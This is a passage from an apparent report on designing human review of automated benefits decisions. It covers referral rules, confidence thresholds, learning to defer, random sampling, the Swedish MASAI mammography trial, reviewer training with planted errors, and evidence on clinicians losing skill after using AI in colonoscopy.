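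The burden on reviewers can grow even when the number of decisions doesn't. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, argue that an organisation should also match its review capacity to growth in what its agents can do. In their example, an agent installs a payment tool and obtains a credential but uses neither. The number of outgoing actions stays the same, although the agent can now do much more damage. The office's maximum load should therefore include time to review a new permission of this kind before the agent receives it.

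Reid and colleagues give no figure for the maximum load and no evidence from an organisation that has tried setting one, so each employer has to find its own. The best basis is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, because a reviewer who has stopped reading can still have a short queue and approve many items per hour. An employer would set the limit at the highest load at which its staff still catch the share it requires. Pausing agents costs money immediately, while missed errors surface months later, so managers will be tempted to raise the limit whenever work piles up. The office could allow an increase only after a fresh test at the higher load, and give the decision to someone whose targets do not depend on how much the agents produce.

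## Deciding which cases a person should see

Once the benefits office has limited its reviewers' load, it has to choose which of the 200 claims an hour they will see. A different referral rule that also sent them 40 claims an hour could let through more errors, or fewer. An organisation with a fixed amount of review can allocate it in four ways.

| Basis for choosing | Claims that a person sees | Errors that slip past |
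|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Those where a mistake would do the most harm or be hardest to undo | Serious mistakes in decisions that look minor |
| The system's confidence | Those where the system reports the most doubt | Confident mistakes |
| Learning to defer | Those where past decisions suggest a person would do better than the system | Kinds of mistake absent from the past decisions |
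| Random sample | Any claim, with equal probability | Most individual mistakes, since the sample is small |

### Severity and reversibility

Risk tiering sorts outputs into levels according to how much harm an error would do and whether anyone could undo it, and each level gets its own form of review. The benefits office already does this by requiring prior approval to stop a running payment but reviewing only a sample of its grants. Because the rule doesn't depend on the system's assessment of its own work, a software update can't weaken it unnoticed. The rule is also easy to audit, since an inspector can pick ten stopped payments and check that each has an approval.

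A tier reflects how bad a mistake would be, not how likely it is. If the system is correct for 99% of the payments it proposes to stop, a clerk reads 100 files, on average, to find one error. People are bad at finding faults that rarely appear, as the baggage and mammogram experiments showed.

The office also has to base the risk tier on the decision the system proposes, which may hide the harm. Suppose the system grants €80 a month to a household that is entitled to €800. The office treats grants as low-risk, but the household can't pay its rent. A better rule would compare the amount granted with the amount claimed and raise the tier when the gap is large.

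### The system's confidence

With a confidence threshold, the system decides a case alone if its confidence score reaches a set level and sends the rest to a person. The office can adjust the threshold so that reviewers receive 40 claims an hour. Reviewers then see far more errors than in a random selection, which helps them stay alert and makes better use of their time.

The method works only as well as the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In *READY or Not* (2026), Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, most of them from Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its verdict as a percentage. On the 375 cases used to set thresholds, the systems got 24% to 34% of verdicts wrong. In the half where each system was most confident,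 they still got 16% to 26% wrong.

Some confidence scores were also too coarse to be useful. Gemini models' scores were 100% on up to 73% of cases, and one model's scores took only five different values across the whole test. No threshold on that model's scores would let a manager refer exactly a fifth of its cases to a person.

#### Why confident errors get through

When the system makes an error with confidence above the threshold, it acts without review by a clerk. Raising the threshold sends that error to a clerk only if the new threshold is higher than the error's score, and for an error at 99% confidence that means reviewing almost every case.

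Such errors often begin with a wrong input. When the office's system misread the new income form, it applied the right rule to the wrong figure, and nothing in the calculation indicated uncertainty. Language models also frequently misstate their confidence, as Reid and colleagues point out.

The office cannot see the problem in its own records. If eight of the 40 proposals referred to clerks each hour are wrong, the records can show a 20% error rate among low-confidence claims, but they don't cover the other 160. Suppose 1% of those are wrong. Then 1.6 bad decisions an hour take effect unread, while clerks who catch 75% of the errors they see miss two. If better training raised that rate to 90%, clerks would miss 0.8 an hour, and two-thirds of the remaining errors would be in claims that nobody opened.

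### Learning to defer

A low-confidence claim is worth a clerk's time only if the clerk is likely to do better than the system. Suppose the clerk has time for one of these three claims.

| Claim | Chance the system is right | Chance the clerk is right | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardship, with no papers to prove it | 55% | 58% | 3 points |
| Tax record contradicts the income form | 80% | 98% | 18 points |
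| Ordinary renewal | 97% | 98% | 1 point |

A confidence threshold would send the clerk the hardship claim, where the clerk is guessing almost as much as the system. The clerk's time is better spent on the contradiction between the two records, because a person who opens both can usually settle it. Learning to defer uses past decisions to estimate how likely the clerk and the system each are to get a case right, then sends the case to whichever is more likely to.

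Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, set out the mathematics. Let $x$ be the facts of a case and $y$ the right answer. The system's answer is $h(x)$, and reviewer $j$ would answer $m_j(x)$. A rule $r(x)$ gives the case to the system if it equals 0 and to reviewer $j$ if it equals $j$. The aim is to choose $h$ and $r$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

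$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{I}[r(x)=0]\,\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y]+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbb{I}[r(x)=j]\,\mathbb{I}[m_j(x)\neq y]\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals one if the statement in its brackets is true and zero if not, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases. The formula therefore gives the share of cases decided wrongly. If reviewers have unlimited time, the best rule leaves a case to the system when the system is more likely to be right than any reviewer, and otherwise sends it to the reviewer most likely to be right.

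#### Limits on each reviewer's workload

If one clerk were better than the system and all the other clerks on every claim, that rule would send her all 200 an hour. Alves and colleagues therefore assign a whole batch of cases at once, subject to what each person can handle in that period. Let $A_{i,a}$ be one if decision-maker $a$ takes case $i$ and zero if not, with $a=0$ for the system, and let $H_j$ be the number of cases that reviewer $j$ can take. The assignment solves

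$$\max_{A}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{a=0}^{J}P(\text{correct}\mid x_i,a)\,A_{i,a}$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a=0}^{J}A_{i,a}=1\ \text{ for every case } i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}A_{i,j}\le H_j\ \text{ for every reviewer } j.$$

The sum at the top is the expected number of correct decisions. The conditions below it require exactly one decision-maker per case and keep every reviewer within their limit. The paper prints a minimum sign in this formula, but its text describes a maximum. It also fixes the exact number of cases each reviewer gets, and mentions an upper limit as an alternative. In the three-claim example, the solution sends the clerk the contradictory records because that raises the total most.

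The limits apply to a short period such as a day, because a workload that is manageable over a month can still be too much on a day when two clerks are ill. The office sets them when it assigns the work, so it does not have to retrain anything when the rota changes. Alves and colleagues also warn against training the system to specialise in the cases it will keep, because it would then be weakest on the cases meant for people and would have to decide some of them whenever too few people were at work.

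The method accounts for severity through the weight given to each type of error. In the fraud cases that the researchers used, their main setting weighted approving one fraudulent account about 17.5 times as heavily as rejecting an honest applicant. A benefits office that copied this weighting would protect itself from overpayment at the expense of people it wrongly refused, so it would have to choose its own weights and be ready to defend them.

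#### How well the evidence supports it

One method uses a model that predicts whether a given reviewer will be right on a given case. It needs only one reviewer's past decision per case, whereas earlier methods for teams assumed that every reviewer had judged every case. In tests on artificial bank-account applications, with a team of nine simulated fraud analysts and six combinations of alert rate and error cost, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In one combination it did no better than distributing the cases at random.

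The test was mainly about how to assign cases. Each analyst took about a tenth of the alerts, as did the automatic classifier, so people handled about nine in ten. The benefits office, by contrast, wants the system to decide most claims alone.

The analysts were also formulas that turned the features of a case into a chance of error, so they did not tire or become more likely to agree with the AI when the queue was long. *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) offered other researchers a data set with 50 simulated analysts because real reviewers' decisions are expensive to collect. Such tests cannot show whether the gain would hold for a team of real clerks whose accuracy changes between morning and late afternoon.

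A harder problem is that the records may not show which past decisions were right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a bank that declines a card payment and so never finds out whether it was fraudulent. In a benefits office, a mistaken grant may be discovered when next year's tax record arrives, but a mistaken refusal stays hidden unless the claimant appeals. A rule that learned from these records would treat every refusal without an appeal as correct.

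Learning to defer can also be unfair to staff. If the best clerk gets the hardest claims, her error rate rises, and a manager who compares raw error rates will think she has got worse. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving each reviewer some randomly chosen cases. The office could then compare clerks on equal terms and would have fresh data for retraining the rule.

### A random sample of the decisions nobody reads

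Random sampling is the only one of the four methods that does not rely on somebody's idea of where the errors are. Every unread claim has the same chance of selection, however routine it looks and whatever the system's level of confidence, so the sample can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected.

If a share $p$ of the unread decisions is wrong, one randomly chosen claim is correct with probability $1-p$, and $n$ of them are all correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of including at least one error, the office needs $(1-p)^n$ to be no more than 0.05, which gives

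$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p=0.01$ this is 298.07, so the office needs 299 checks. At five minutes each, they take about 25 hours.

That figure assumes the reviewer notices every error in the sample. If reviewers catch only half, they will find errors in 0.5% of claims instead of 1%, and the office will need 598 checks, or about 50 hours.

| Share of unread decisions that are wrong | Checks if reviewers catch every error | Checks if they catch half |
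|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 (5 hours) | 119 (10 hours) |
| 1% | 299 (25 hours) | 598 (50 hours) |
| 0.1% | 2,995 (250 hours) | 5,990 (499 hours) |

Slower checking may take no more time in total. If spending nine minutes on each claim instead of five raised the detection rate from 50% to 90%, the office would need 332 checks, which would also take 50 hours. Clerks should decide sampled claims before they see the system's answer, for the same reason as with referred claims.

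At 50 sampled claims a day, the rate in the office's staffing plan, 299 checks take six working days and 598 take twelve. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a single day's sample has only a 39% chance of including an error. A sudden fault shows up much faster. If an update made 10% of the unread decisions wrong, that day's sample would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one.

When reviewers find no errors, the office has to take into account how often they miss one. If they check 299 claims and find nothing wrong, the office can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, provided the reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, the office can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2% are wrong. Measuring the error rate takes more work than looking for one error. To estimate a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, the office would need about 1,500 checks,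 or 127 hours, even with perfect reviewers.

The office can find more errors in the same hours by sampling the riskiest decisions more heavily. Suppose 32 of the 160 unread decisions each hour are refusals, and 3% of those are wrong. Wrong refusals then make up 0.6% of all unread decisions, so a random sample of all unread decisions needs 498 checks to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A sample drawn only from refusals needs 99, which takes just over eight hours. The office must still check a smaller sample of the grants, or it will never find errors like the one that gave a household €80 instead of €800.

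### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening is the best-tested example of using AI to decide how much human attention a case receives. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) as the first randomised controlled trial to put AI into a screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to standard double reading or AI-supported screening.

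In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas. The figures for readings and for cancers found at screening come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). The interval-cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The last two rows come from the final analysis by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026).

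| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant rise in false alarms. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, before the next round or within two years of the last scheduled one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

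The protocol required the interval cancer rate with AI to be no more than 20% higher than the rate without it. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The interval's upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial met its standard. Because the interval includes 1, the lower rate with AI could be due to chance.

The gain in sensitivity is also hard to interpret, because screening with AI found 76 more cancers but only 11 fewer appeared between screening rounds. Some of the other 65 would probably have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and some might never have caused harm. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's analyses had deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint. We therefore can't tell from them how many of the 65 belong to each group.

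#### What made the triage trustworthy

The researchers could measure misses without relying on the software or on the radiologists who used it. Missed cancers tend to come to light whatever score the mammogram received, because a woman with a growing tumour eventually sees a doctor. Random assignment showed how many of these interval cancers to expect with two readers. In an interim check on the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, which was enough to show that detection had not dropped. Measuring interval cancers took longer. Participants completed two years of follow-up by December 2025, and the results appeared in January 2026.

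Every mammogram still had at least one human reader, which matters because many cancers do not get the top score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied the same version of the software to past Norwegian examinations. The software gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and 45.0% of the interval cancers. About one in eight screening cancers therefore had a lower score, and in MASAI those mammograms would have gone to a single radiologist. Many interval cancers are hard or impossible to see on the earlier image, so a low score there is not always a mistake. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the screening cancers but to no more of the interval cancers, so an update can improve triage for one kind of case and leave another unchanged.

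MASAI supports moving low-risk cases from two readers to one. The benefits office has gone from one reader to none for 160 claims an hour, and the trial offers no evidence that this is safe. The trial also can't separate the effect of the triage from that of the marks on the images, so an office that copied only the triage might not find more errors. The trial's measurement is worth copying, with an outcome that doesn't depend on the referral rule. For the office, the nearest equivalent is a full, independent decision on a random sample of unread claims.

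### Measuring reliability and the burden of review together

Few organisations can run a trial with 100,000 people before they choose a product. Chatrath and colleagues tested a cheaper method, READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), on the patient-record questions. It measures how reliable the system and its reviewers are together, and how much review that takes. In this study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly equal accuracy but review rates of 39.2% and 29.6%, the figures used in the staffing calculation.

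If the system decides a share $c$ of cases alone and is right on a share $a$ of those, and reviewers are right on a share $a_h$ of the rest, the reliability of the whole arrangement is

$$R=c\,a+(1-c)\,a_h$$

The researchers split the 750 cases in half. On one half, they looked for the confidence threshold that needed the least review while still reaching the target reliability of 76% plus a safety margin of five points. They then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other half. A system passed only if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval was at least 76%.

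Across the range of targets tried, 95% of the chosen thresholds passed the separate test with the margin and 46% passed without it. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, 10.9% of cases, and scored 76.2% on the second half, but it failed because the lower end of its interval was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only by sending every case to a reviewer, because its five confidence values gave no workable threshold that would send fewer.

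Accuracy and the quality of the confidence scores were almost unrelated across the 16 systems, so a buyer has to measure both.

#### The assumption about reviewers

The study explicitly assumed that reviewers would get 90% of the referred cases right, but it did not measure any reviewers. It calculated that Sonnet 5 would still pass with reviewer accuracy as low as 67.7%, and GPT-5.4 with accuracy as low as 80.5%. Jain and colleagues' unassisted raters were 69.3% accurate on low-confidence sentences. That was a different task, but at that accuracy Sonnet 5 would pass and GPT-5.4 would fail. Referred cases are the hard ones, so accuracy measured on ordinary cases would overstate how well reviewers do on them.

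The formula can also be used to estimate where the remaining errors are. Sonnet 5 with its reviewers reached an estimated 85.6% reliability with 29.6% of cases under review. If reviewers got 90% of those right, the system must have been right on about 84% of the cases it decided alone. Roughly 11% of all cases would then be wrong without any person having reviewed them, and 3% would be wrong after review, so about four out of five remaining errors would be in unreviewed cases.

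A benefits office could use the same procedure with its own claims and replace the assumed 90% with the detection and error rates from its planted faults. The basic version of READY treats every failure alike, so a wrong refusal counts the same as a small overpayment. The framework allows an extra limit on the probability of severe failures, and the office should set one for wrong refusals. The framework requires the office to rerun the cases and the test after any material change to the AI system.

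### A wrong refusal that looked routine

Suppose a woman with no income applies for benefits, and the system adds the salary of someone else with the same name to her file. Her form is complete and the calculation is simple. The system refuses her claim with 99% confidence and sends the letter at 6 p.m.

The confidence threshold leaves her claim unread. A learned rule would probably do the same, because the records it learned from would show few wrong refusals of this kind as errors. The supervisor's alert goes off when refusals double, and hers adds only one. If the office spends an eight-hour day reading a random sample of 50 of the 1,280 unread claims, the chance that hers is included is about 4%.

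Choosing cases by severity is the only method that would reliably put her file in front of a clerk, and only if the office had someone read every refusal. That would add 32 claims an hour, raising the load from 3.33 to 6 and the number of reviewers needed on duty from five to nine. If 3% of these refusals are wrong and clerks catch half of the errors, the extra review would stop about four wrong refusals in an eight-hour day, at about eight hours of staff time for each household that keeps its income. An office that could afford this would have a good case for doing it, but when only about one refusal in 33 is wrong, clerks may well catch fewer than half of the errors.

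An office that can't afford it should sample refusals heavily and act on what it finds. If a clerk finds a salary on the wrong file, staff can search past refusals for other claimants who share a name with another person, reopen those claims and add a rule that compares dates of birth. The woman may then get her money because a clerk found the error in somebody else's claim. If the office corrects only that claim, the sample doesn't help her.

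The claimant also knows that she has no salary, a fact none of the referral rules can use. If the refusal letter named the income figure and its source, and told her how to ask for a clerk, she could refer her own claim. The office would have to plan for the extra work these requests would give reviewers. People who can't read the letter, or who have given up on the office, would still depend on their cases being sampled for review.

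## Training reviewers and keeping them competent

If a woman's file lists a stranger's salary, having a clerk open her claim will help only if the clerk can spot the mistake. The clerk has to know whose income counts, suspect that the system confuses people who share a name, and be prepared to overrule it. An office that has taught its clerks one of these things can't assume that they have learned the others.

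### Three parts of competence

A competent reviewer knows the subject, knows how the particular AI system fails, and is willing and authorised to disagree with it.

The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment knew their subject, yet they got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. An IT analyst who keeps the benefits office's error log knows that the system misread the new income form, but she can't judge whether a claimant without papers has proved hardship. A new clerk who distrusts computers may be willing and authorised to reject any of the system's decisions, but will hold up valid payments along with wrong refusals. Poland's job advisers knew their clients and could see doubtful classifications, but some managers discouraged them from making changes.

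| Part of competence | Sign that a clerk lacks it | How the office can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the subject | Wrong decisions even without a proposal from the system | Past claims, decided with the system switched off |
| Knowing how the system fails | Good decisions alone, but approval of wrong proposals | Planted errors copied from the error log |
| Willingness and authority to disagree | Approval of an error that the clerk had noticed | A conversation after a missed error about what the clerk saw and why it went through |

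A general course of the kind Article 4 of the AI Act encourages covers only some of the second part, because it explains how AI systems fail but not how the reviewer's own system fails. The competence and authority that Article 26(2) requires of reviewers cover all three parts. If a clerk notices errors but loses time by rejecting them, more training won't help, and the clerk's manager has to change the target.

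### How nuclear operators train

Section 55.4 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, part of the rules for reactor operators, defines a "systems approach to training" with five elements. The benefits office could follow them in the same order.

1. Analyse the job. The office lists what reviewers do, such as comparing the income form with the tax record or holding a day's letters.
2. Write objectives that describe performance after training. "Understands identity errors" is too vague to test. "Finds the wrong person's record in a file within five minutes" is not.
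3. Design and give the training to meet those objectives. Reactor operators do much of theirs in a simulator. The office's equivalent is a copy of its software loaded with old claims, where no decision reaches a claimant.
4. Test whether each trainee has met the objectives.
5. Watch how trained people perform on the job and revise the course accordingly.

The fifth element matters most for an AI system that changes, because a course based on last year's error log can be out of date after a major update.

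Reviewers need to keep up their skills after they qualify. Licensed operators follow a requalification programme that lasts no more than 24 months, with a written examination and an operating test every year. They must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep their licence active, and anyone who falls short must work 40 supervised hours on shift before working independently again. The office could require each clerk to decide some claims unaided every quarter, and have a colleague supervise anyone who returns from a long absence.

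Reactor operators need simulator training because they almost never face serious accidents at work. Claims clerks see plenty of ordinary errors, so their simulator time should go to rare, harmful ones.

### False threats at the airport

Airports train and test their screeners during ordinary work. Many objects look quite different in an X-ray image, so screeners have to learn to recognise them. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies have shown that screeners need computer-based training to reach and maintain a high detection rate, and international regulations require initial and recurrent training.

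Threat image projection adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require it, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). A screener who spots the threat immediately learns that it was fake. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

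Airports have used the system mainly to train and monitor staff, but planted threats might also help people find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this with students who searched for a letter T among misshapen Ls. A T appeared in only 10% of the ordinary displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T, and showed the students afterwards where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. False alarms stayed rare. Spreading the extra displays through the session worked as well as showing a similar set in one block.

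In the next experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they found more real Ts but no more real Os. When a letter made up only a fifth of the planted targets, they found slightly more real ones. In a third experiment, which tracked eye movements, students found 75.6% of the real targets with planting and 68.0% without it, although they inspected no more items before giving up. They may have found more because their eyes went sooner to shapes that resembled the letter planted most often. A final experiment indicated that the gain came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone.

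The effect may be weaker in an office. In the first experiment, planting raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%, and matching that in an office would take far too many fake claims. A wrong refusal also has no visual shape that a clerk can learn to look for. Planting didn't help people find kinds of target that hadn't been planted, which is probably the most useful result for AI review. It suggests that clerks who practise on wrong incomes won't get better at noticing wrong identities.

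### Planting errors in a review queue

The office can train its reviewers with the same seeded errors it would use to measure them. If it adds two planted claims an hour to the 40 that the system refers, the offered load rises from 3.33 to 3.5 and the office gets 16 tests in an eight-hour day. It would then take about 18 working days to collect the 290 planted claims needed for a reasonably precise detection rate, without a separate test session that clerks could prepare for.

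#### Which errors to plant

The office needs planted claims for the kinds of error that clerks seldom meet. One in five of the referred proposals is already wrong, which is enough to keep clerks expecting errors in general. But a proposal that confuses two people of the same name arrives about once every 17 hours across the whole office. If one planted claim in ten contained that error, clerks would meet a planted one every five hours. The office should choose which kinds of error to plant by the harm they do, and add new kinds as appeals and random samples reveal them.

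Each planted claim needs a hidden label so that the software withdraws it after the clerk's decision and sends no letter or payment. The clerk should then see the correct answer and the document that proves it.

#### What to measure

The main figure is the detection rate for each kind of error. Some planted claims should carry correct proposals, to show how often clerks wrongly reject them. The office should also record how long clerks spend on each claim.

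Individual scores are much less reliable than the team's. If ten clerks share 320 planted errors a month, each gets 32. A clerk who truly catches 75% has about a 1 in 12 chance of scoring below 65% in any month by chance alone. Among ten equally good clerks, at least one would score below 65% in more than half of all months. An office that copied the airports' monthly standard would often send the wrong person for remedial training, so it should combine several months of results before judging anyone.

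#### When reviewers recognise the test

Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, because the image is flawed or the scenario makes no sense, and that this could make the system less effective. Clerks can also recognize planted claims, whose income might be a suspiciously round figure or whose scanned form might be cleaner than a real one. If the office plants exactly 16 claims a day, clerks who talk to each other may relax once they have counted 16.

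An office that tests its clerks with planted erroneous claims can make them harder to recognise by building each one from a real past error with the personal details changed, using it only once and varying the number per day. To check this, it can ask a few clerks to sort a mixed pile into planted and real claims. If they do better than chance, the planted claims need more work. The office can also compare the share of planted errors that clerks catch with the share of real errors they catch, using a second, unhurried reader to find the real errors later. If clerks catch 90% of the planted errors and 60% of the real ones, the planted errors are either recognisable or too easy, and the office should leave the 90% out of any report on how well review works.

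Staff should know that the office plants errors, but not when. Managers who hide the practice will probably lose their staff's trust when someone finds out.

### Does training reduce automation bias?

There is little evidence that teaching people about automation bias protects them from it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which physicians trained in AI literacy were still misled by wrong advice from a model. All the physicians in the trial were trained, so it can't show whether untrained ones would have done worse. The review also finds that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biases in thinking do, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results.

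It is unknown how long any protection from training lasts. The airport research suggests that screeners need refreshers to keep up a visual skill such as recognising a knife in a bag, but the ability to resist a plausible wrong answer may fade at a different rate.

Having people judge a case before they see the advice, as in Yan's experiment with trainee teachers, has better support than warning them, and it doesn't rely on clerks remembering earlier training. The office would therefore do better to spend its training hours having clerks decide old claims that the system got wrong, before they see its proposals, than giving a presentation about bias.

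### The colonoscopy study

People keep a skill through their work only if the work still requires it. Bainbridge predicted that plant operators would lose their skills, and the best-known test of that idea with modern AI comes from colonoscopy. Doctors inspect the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of how well they search is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

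Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to allow doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

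| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times their earlier level. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

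#### What the critics said

The main difficulty is that other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the four centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between periods of about the same length. The later patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed, and the doctors were handling far more cases.

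The researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this an important gap because a shorter look could by itself lower the detection rate. She adds that the detection rate was low compared with the 35% US target, so the result may not apply there. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

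The third row of the table also gives reason for doubt. Randomised trials have usually found that this kind of AI raises detection, yet the rate with AI on was below the rate before AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become worse at detection and the software made up for part of the decline, and that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already affected. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered both later figures. The study cannot separate these explanations, and its researchers called the work hypothesis-generating in a published reply to letters.

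#### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured how often examinations found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a rate that Norway's quality register uses in place of the adenoma detection rate.

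| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, they did no better or worse once AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That range excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, though the two studies counted different things. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, so the figures would not show whether doctors became worse at finding the smallest ones.

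The trial is not a direct replication, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after AI is withdrawn. They also mention a three-year study in which detection without AI did not decline, but doctors may have improved with experience over that time. The same objection applies to their own less experienced group, whose last phase came on average 17 months after the first. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review that weighs both studies, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

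The benefits office resembles the Polish centres more than the Norwegian ones, because its clerks would use the system every day with no end date. If the Polish result is real, a recovery after the system is removed would not help them much.

#### Lost skill or lost attention

The doctors may have looked less carefully, since people with nearly three decades of experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI leaves doctors less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less over the image when AI was marking polyps, and another in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

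The two kinds of loss need different remedies. Planting errors and having clerks decide before they see the AI's answer can restore attention, but restoring lost knowledge takes practice at the underlying work. An office can find out which kind of loss it has by testing clerks with and without the AI. In their letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods of ordinary work or simulation with the AI switched off. They see the shift as a reallocation of skill that becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. Their argument is reasonable for a doctor who uses the freed attention to inspect the bowel more thoroughly, but it fits a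 benefits clerk less well because much of the clerk's job is to notice when the AI is wrong.

### Training hours come out of review hours

If the benefits office adds training without adding staff, its five review desks will be empty part of the time. Training for 5% of a 40-hour week takes each reviewer two hours, and training for 15% takes six.

The staffing plan allowed 20% for leave and training together. The last column of the table gives the payroll needed to keep all five desks filled if leave takes 15%.

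| Share of time spent on training | Utilisation with no extra staff | Claims an hour at 70% utilisation | People on the payroll to keep five reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 42 | 10 |
| 5% | 70% | 39.9 | 10 |
| 15% | 78% | 35.7 | 12 |

If training takes 5% of clerks' time, the team can just keep up with the 40 claims that arrive each hour. This needs no new post, because the office had already rounded its payroll up from 9.4 people to ten. At 15%, the team falls more than four claims an hour short, and clerks would have to hurry or let the queue grow unless the office hired two more people.

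Training can recover some of the time it takes. Suppose again that half of the errors clerks miss return as hour-long appeals. Training that takes 5% of the five reviewers' time uses a quarter of a staff-hour per hour, which the office recovers if clerks catch about 81% of errors instead of 75%. If training takes 15% of their time, they would have to catch about 94%. These sums understate the benefits of training because they ignore what a correct decision is worth to a claimant. Even so, 5% seems a sensible routine level, and 15% seems to suit new clerks and the weeks after a major software update.

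Managers under pressure will cut training first, since a cancelled session shortens today's queue. US reactor operators who skip requalification can't keep working under their licence, but an office would have to make its own rule, for instance by taking clerks with overdue training off the referred claims.

### Where the next experts come from

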